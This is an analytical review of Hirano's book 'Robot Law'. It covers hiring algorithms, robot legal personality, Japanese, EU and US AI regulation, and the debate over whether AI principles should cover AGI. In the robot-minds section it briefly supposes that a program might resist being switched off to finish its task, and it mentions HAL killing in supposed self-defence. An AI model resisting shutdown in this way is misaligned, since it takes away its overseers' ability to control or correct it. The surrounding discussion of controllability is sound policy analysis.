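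The best reply to all this is that human recruiters are biased and opaque too. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues named the opposite error "algorithm aversion". In their experiment modelled on business school admissions, people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to go back to less accurate human forecasts. The American law professor Andrew Woods complains that critics of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which disadvantaged women, never showed that it was worse than Amazon's human recruiters.

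Hirano compares this reply to a Japanese joke that crossing on a red light isn't scary if everyone does it together. He would correct both kinds of bias, as orchestras did when they put auditions behind a screen and hired more women. That is a good long-term policy, but it doesn't help an employer who has to choose this year between a biased program and a more biased manager. Hirano would keep the manager until somebody proves the program better. This is reasonable if the program's quality is unknown, but hard to defend if the manager does worse on good tests.

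Hirano raised these concerns with the Cabinet Office study group whose work led to Japan's AI law of 2025. By then some foreign rules were stricter. According to his slides and the 2024 article, New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act in principle bans software that infers emotions at work. Japan still relies a good deal on people checking automated decisions. Under the economy ministry's 2026 guidance on civil liability, users are expected to check the output of AI that assists human decisions, though many of them will do it badly if Green is right.

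### Robot minds

The sixth chapter is about what should happen if robots have feelings, and Ikeda describes its subject as robots and consciousness. Hirano doesn't rule out that robots could have feelings. In his article on AGI, written in 2020 and published in March 2021, he criticises AI researchers who insist that a machine can never have an instinct to survive or reproduce. He calls this short-sighted because some scientists are combining biology with machines or trying to imitate the brain. He also cites a forecast in a 2017 government report that research modelled on the whole brain would produce human-like AI within ten to twenty years.

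These are reasons to take the question seriously, but a drive to survive isn't the same as consciousness. A program might resist being switched off just because it couldn't finish its task. In law, self-defence applies to someone with a life or body to protect, so the suggestion that HAL killed in self-defence assumes that HAL had one.

Legal personality is the ability to own property, make contracts and answer for debts in court. It doesn't require feelings, since companies have it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing any damage they caused. The proposal dealt with liability and didn't depend on whether robots have feelings.

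The main objection to giving robots legal personality is that it would let makers escape responsibility. In a hypothetical case, a maker gives each robot a fund of 10 million yen, and one robot causes an injury that costs 100 million. If only the robot is liable, the victim loses 90 million yen and the maker keeps its profits. A legislature could prevent this by requiring full insurance or by keeping the maker liable too, but neither requires making the robot a person. An expert group appointed by the European Commission concluded in 2019 that liability did not require legal personality for robots, since existing people and organisations could answer for the harm. The European Parliament's 2020 proposal put liability on operators.

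Hirano's course readings include the Parliament's committee report, the expert group's report and a 2018 open letter to the Commission from AI and robotics experts. He also gave a talk in February 2022 on legal personality for AI in self-driving cars. But the outline, his articles and his slides don't show whether he supports legal personality or rights for robots.

In the 2023 talk, Hirano gives a hint about liability by citing the American law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa's view that the creators of a runaway algorithm must answer for it, as Dr Frankenstein should for his monster. This view fits poorly with the idea of an electronic person that pays in its maker's place. But Ajunwa was writing about hiring software, so we can't infer from the comparison what Hirano thinks people would owe a robot that could suffer.

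## Rules for AI in the later editions, and how the book was received

The last chapter of *Robot Law* covers what governments ask of AI developers. Hirano describes three approaches (2019 edition, pp. 267–268). Europe follows the precautionary principle, which lets a government restrict something that looks dangerous before anyone has proved it harmful. The United States practises "permissionless development", in which companies may build what they like without prior approval but are held responsible for any damage afterwards. Japan issues non-binding principles and guidelines, which lawyers call soft law.

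Hirano's 2021 slides cite the book for this comparison, then add an explanation from legal history without a page reference. In continental Europe, legislatures lay down rules in advance in codes like Napoleon's. America inherited the common law, in which judges make much of the law by settling disputes after they arise. Japan learned mostly from continental Europe before the Second World War and mostly from America after it. Hirano puts a question mark beside the United Kingdom, a common law country that had spent decades inside the EU.

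The explanation is probably weak, because America doesn't let companies sell a new medicine without approval, and the European Parliament's 2020 liability proposal dealt with harm after the event. In the 2020 article on AGI, Hirano himself gives a more ordinary reason for Japan's choice. Business strongly opposed binding rules, and the communications ministry thought it better to have the big global technology companies help write voluntary ones and then keep to them. Koichi Hori, an AI researcher on the ministry's expert council, said there that the members had been working towards a non-regulatory text midway between the American and European positions. So Japan's middle position was at least partly deliberate.

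Europe still fits the scheme well. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on other uses before a product reaches the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission can also evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. But the Act largely exempts research before release, so development itself is freer in Europe than "precautionary" suggests.

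Hirano's label for the American approach, which he explains as leaving judges to deal with harm after it happens, has held up less well. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). None of these laws requires developers to seek permission, but they all impose duties before anyone is hurt.

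The federal government has gone further without a new statute. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

### From Takamatsu to the OECD

Japan's soft law on AI goes back to eight draft principles from April 2016. The communications minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented them to the other G7 ministers in Takamatsu as a starting point for discussion. Hirano's 2025 slides list them as transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. Controllability meant that humans could control a network of AI systems, and transparency meant that they could explain and verify its behaviour.

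Hirano chaired the ministry's subcommittee on principles for AI development. By the summer of 2017, the eight principles had become nine. He then joined a Cabinet Office council on "human-centric" AI. He also became one of Japan's two representatives in the OECD's expert group, which met in Paris in September and November 2018 and at MIT in January 2019. The OECD adopted its principles in May 2019, and the G20 followed in June.

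In the slides, Hirano presents this as Japan leading the way to an international standard. The dates show that Japan started early, but not how much the OECD took from it, because almost anyone drawing up such a list would include transparency, safety and accountability. Controllability is a better test of Japan's influence because it is less obvious, and none of the OECD's five principles has that name. The OECD came closer to it in 2024, when it added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves badly.

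Hirano's influence is easier to see in the Cabinet Office principles of March 2019, which recommend that AI developers have some grounding in the social sciences and humanities. He reports in the 2020 article that he first proposed that wording. He hoped developers would learn from ethics and from law and literature, including from fiction.

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also had a commercial reason for writing principles. In its *報告書2019* (2019), it worried that public anxiety about opacity and loss of control would hold back the development and use of AI. It attached guidelines for AI users to build trust as well as reduce risk.

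### Should the principles cover AGI?

Although the principles were not binding, companies fought over their scope because they expected customers and officials to treat them as rules. Some companies objected to covering AGI, which did not exist.

Preferred Networks (2018), a Tokyo company that develops AI, put the sceptical case carefully in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見*, an opinion for the Cabinet Office council. It pointed out that the meaning of "AI" changes over time. Researchers once used the term for search algorithms and symbol processing, which are now considered ordinary computing, and deep learning will probably stop being called AI too. A council that wants principles for "AI" therefore has to specify which systems it means.

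AGI was one candidate. The company's example was "A New Era Family", a story by a team at the communications ministry in which a humanlike robot helps around the house in the 2030s. The company argued that nobody could yet see a technical path to such a robot, and that a debate that assumes one may not reflect real risks and benefits. Fiction makes this worse because it is easy to discuss and can draw attention away from dangers that society actually faces. The company wanted the debate to use specific, realistic scenarios instead.

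The opinion did not claim that AI is harmless, and Hiroshi Maruyama, who co-wrote it, later listed some of the harms in an essay for other researchers, *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと*: face recognition that invades privacy, fake news, and worse conditions for workers whose employers optimise everything. He asked his colleagues to describe the technology accurately so that people could "fear appropriately".

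Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, was more concerned about the harm caution could do. Its task force on AI accepted that risks need suitable precautions, but thought existing principles overemphasised the negative side. It cited Japan's guidelines on human embryonic stem cells, which it blamed for delaying research in the country. It also complained of warnings about technologies with no prospect of being realised. Yet *AI活用戦略* (Keidanren, 2019), which did not mention AGI, listed among the features of current AI that its results are hard to explain and that it copes poorly with unfamiliar events.

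At the time this was a strong case. Courts and employers were already using software that might discriminate, and discussing HAL 9000 left a committee less time for hiring tools. In his 2021 slides, Hirano cites Preferred Networks and Keidanren for the view that AGI should not be subject even to soft law, which makes the critics sound more extreme than they do in the passages he quotes in 2020. Those passages call for caution and accuracy, not an exemption.

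### Hirano's reply

Hirano answers them at length, and somewhat heatedly, in the 2020 article. He compares law-school hypotheticals to thought experiments in ethics, and supports the comparison by citing a Japanese ethics textbook that discusses *Never Let Me Go*, Kazuo Ishiguro's novel about clones raised to supply organs. Readers who care about the fictional clones think harder about real transplants.

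A more useful example is the film *Elysium* (2013). Its hero is a factory worker with a criminal record from his youth. Because of that record, a robot police officer harasses him and a robot parole officer extends his supervision. Hirano connects this to software that American courts were already using in sentencing and parole decisions, and that critics accused of bias against Black defendants. In this case fiction draws attention to a present danger, the opposite of what Preferred Networks feared.

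It doesn't settle whether principles should cover AGI, though, because a machine doesn't need general intelligence to extend someone's parole unfairly. On that question, Hirano argues that if people wait until AGI is almost here to think about safety, they will have to improvise, and he doubts that improvised measures would be ready in time. He also quotes an American article on the dilemma that people must understand AGI to manage it but may not be able to understand it until they have built it.

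Hirano says stories should inform more than they prejudice, but this limit is hard to apply outside a courtroom. Nobody on a government committee or at a newspaper has a judge's job of excluding prejudicial stories, and the person telling a story is usually the most convinced that it is fair. Hirano is right that stories persuade better than abstractions, for which he cites the protests after the killing of George Floyd, but a story about a danger that will never arrive can be just as persuasive.

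### What the council decided

The communications ministry's council had already ruled on the matter. Hirano prints extracts from its record, apparently from July 2017, with company names removed. A global computer company asked the council to leave AGI out of the draft guidelines. The company's adviser said that even non-binding guidelines would restrict research in practice, and that the council could take up AGI once its arrival was clearly foreseeable.

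Most of the members Hirano quotes disagreed. A consumer representative had already called the draft common sense and warned that users would worry about developers who couldn't accept it. Takehiro Ohya, a legal philosopher, thought that, given the uncertainty, the principles should cover AGI at first and drop it if it proved safe. Otherwise a company could escape the principles just by calling its product AGI. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer, expected guidelines to help AGI research. An executive from another company accepted including AGI because the text was non-binding and could be revised.

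The council kept AGI within the scope of the nine principles. Hirano was not a neutral reporter of this decision, since he chaired the subcommittee on development principles and spoke against exempting AGI. He told the council that an exemption would free AGI developers from all nine principles. His article presents the decision after the arguments from Preferred Networks and Keidanren, but those arguments came later, in 2018 and 2019, so the council cannot have been rejecting them. Both organizations did get a hearing at the Cabinet Office's own council, whose attendance list names Hirano and Maruyama as members and Hiroaki Kitano, who led Keidanren's task force, as vice-chair.

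Events have supported Hirano on timing. Keidanren's task force had quoted Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as saying that humanity needs AI to survive, and Hirano complained that the task force ignored well-known people who had warned of the dangers. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. On that forecast, the time when the computer company wanted to begin has arrived. Maruyama's subject has also changed. In March 2025 he gave a talk called *超知能のある社会*, "A Society with Superintelligence".

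Still, it was reasonable to say in 2018 that nobody could see the path. The council's victory was also modest, because a principle that people should be able to control AI doesn't specify how the developer of an AGI can manage it.

### The 2024 edition and the AI law of 2025

The last chapter, on AI principles, most needed updating after 2019, because the EU had since negotiated its AI Act and Japan had published guidelines for AI businesses in April 2024, a month before the new edition. Neither Hirano's slides nor the outline of his 2025 course describes what that edition added, so it is unclear how much of this he covered.

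Hirano's interests had shifted by the time of his later talks. In March 2025 he contrasted trustworthy AI with AI that is uncontrollable, unforeseeable, opaque, unaccountable, inaccurate, unfair or unsuited to its task. He had expanded the two main dangers of the fifth chapter to seven, and several of the new ones fit hiring software better than robots. He also listed the book's subtitle, "Toward Coexistence of AI and Humans", under the danger of relying on AI too much.

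The Diet passed Japan's AI law in May 2025, a year after the 2024 edition, so the book doesn't cover it, but Hirano went through the bill in his March slides. Article 3 calls for measures such as transparency because AI used for improper purposes or by inappropriate methods may assist crime, leak personal data or infringe copyright. Article 13 requires the state to draw up guidelines in keeping with international norms. Article 16 requires it to study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and allows it to respond with guidance, advice and information. Businesses must cooperate with government policy, but the law sets no fines for those that don't.

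Hirano reads "inappropriate methods" as covering automated decisions about people, the risk he had stressed to the Cabinet Office study group. The phrase is broad enough for that reading, but it gives a rejected job applicant no right to an explanation, and the state would respond to a bad hiring tool mainly with advice.

The law fits the Japanese column of Hirano's table surprisingly well, because it is a statute that requires the government to write soft law. Some companies had thought even this was premature. Preferred Networks (2024), in *AIの法制度について*, told the study group that existing guidelines were the right framework and that the government should first see how voluntary efforts worked. It also rejected the idea of starting with strict rules and loosening them later, arguing that Japanese companies would have lost the competition by then.

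Guidelines under the new law followed quickly. The Japan Association of New Economy (2025), a business group, wrote in its opinion paper (*意見書*) on the draft that the guidelines set no absolute standard and leave each organisation to act voluntarily in light of its role and the AI it uses. The association liked this approach but objected to having only about a week to comment. In June 2026 it made the same complaint about the draft national AI plan, for which it had less than a week. In his slides, Hirano names participation by companies, academics and consumer groups as a basic feature of Japanese soft law. If the government leaves these groups no time to take part, the case for voluntary rules over binding ones is much weaker.

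### How a reviewer saw it

Ikeda's review of the 2019 edition was harsh at first and kinder later. He had expected Hirano to discuss how the law on robots should change, but the book mainly reported cases and guidelines. He found it rough and short of explanation in places for an introduction, and thought it covered too many viewpoints to examine any of them in the depth a specialist work needs. He thought Hirano should have narrowed the subject.

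He then partly withdrew the complaint. Robot law was so little known that he had never heard of it himself, and he thought the first task for people in the field was to share their concerns as widely as possible. He considered a single wide-ranging volume valuable for that purpose and called the book essential reading for beginners.

The two judgements are more compatible than they seem, since a beginner may well want an overview of the whole field and accept that some parts lack depth. However, Ikeda was training in human sciences, and he says almost nothing about the quality of the legal argument in the fifth chapter, where Hirano's experience matters most. A specialist in product liability would need to test his complaint about depth against that chapter.

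Ikeda most admired the book's defence of AI principles. By his account, Hirano insists that principles such as respect for human rights, transparency and safety are common sense, and that people who say they will stunt robotics lack common sense. Hirano points to nuclear power, from which Japan suffered in the war and again after the 2011 earthquake. The passage moved Ikeda, who wanted Japan to take the message to the world. But it proves less than he thought. Nuclear power shows that a technology can do terrible harm, which Keidanren had never denied. Keidanren had asked whether particular rules would do more harm than good, and accusing critics of lacking common sense doesn't answer that question.

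### Was it Japan's first?

The publisher's claim that Hirano's book was Japan's first introduction to robot law is defensible if "introduction" means a book, because articles on the subject came earlier. Fumio Shimpo used the phrase "the dawn of robot law" in the title of a 2016 article, and Shimpo (2017), *ロボット法をめぐる法領域別課題の鳥瞰*, surveyed the problems across constitutional, administrative, civil and criminal law.

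Natsui (2017), in *アシモフの原則の終焉*, doubted that robot law could exist as a field. The article appeared in March, eight months before Hirano's book, and notes that there were still few books on robots and law. The leading ones it lists are foreign. Natsui's argument challenges a basic premise of Hirano's approach, because it holds that norms can govern only what somebody can control. Industrial robots are controllable by definition, since technical standards exclude anything that isn't, so Natsui argues that the law on them should be called industrial robot law. If "robot" instead means any self-regulating system, the term covers many systems that nobody controls, and Natsui considers norms for those pointless.

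Hirano makes uncontrollability the core of robot law, while Natsui thinks it makes such a law impossible. They are closer on whom the law addresses. Natsui agrees that norms work on the people who make, own or manage a robot, and assigns their liability to ordinary tort law. Hirano's fifth chapter is largely about such people. Their remaining disagreement is mostly over whether the subject deserves its own name, though Natsui allows that problems belonging to no existing field might count as true robot law.

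Other books on the subject came out within months of Hirano's. Ashiba and Makino's guide to the legal practice of AI, *人工知能（AI）関連技術の法的実務の課題と対応の方向性*, seems to have come out some months earlier and also covers robots, drones and self-driving cars, but it is a handbook for businesses on AI in general. In January 2018, two months after Hirano's first edition, Shimpo supervised a translation of Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* (2013), which sorts the legal problems into 27 types. The translation has the same main Japanese title as Hirano's book, *ロボット法*, and the CiNii catalogue lists copies of it in 190 libraries. Yanaga and Shishido's *Robot / AI to Ho* followed in April 2018, with chapters by 13 jurists. Shishido calls it an introduction too, but each jurist could write from their own specialism, which is one way to avoid the thinness that bothered Ikeda.

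"Foundational" is a much stronger claim than "first", and the evidence for it is weak. Three editions in under seven years suggest steady demand. The compulsory course at Chuo is weaker evidence, since Hirano teaches it and was the faculty's dean in 2025. Hosei University's flyer for the electronic version suggests some interest elsewhere. Hirano constantly cites the book in his articles and talks, but this shows only how important it is to his own work.
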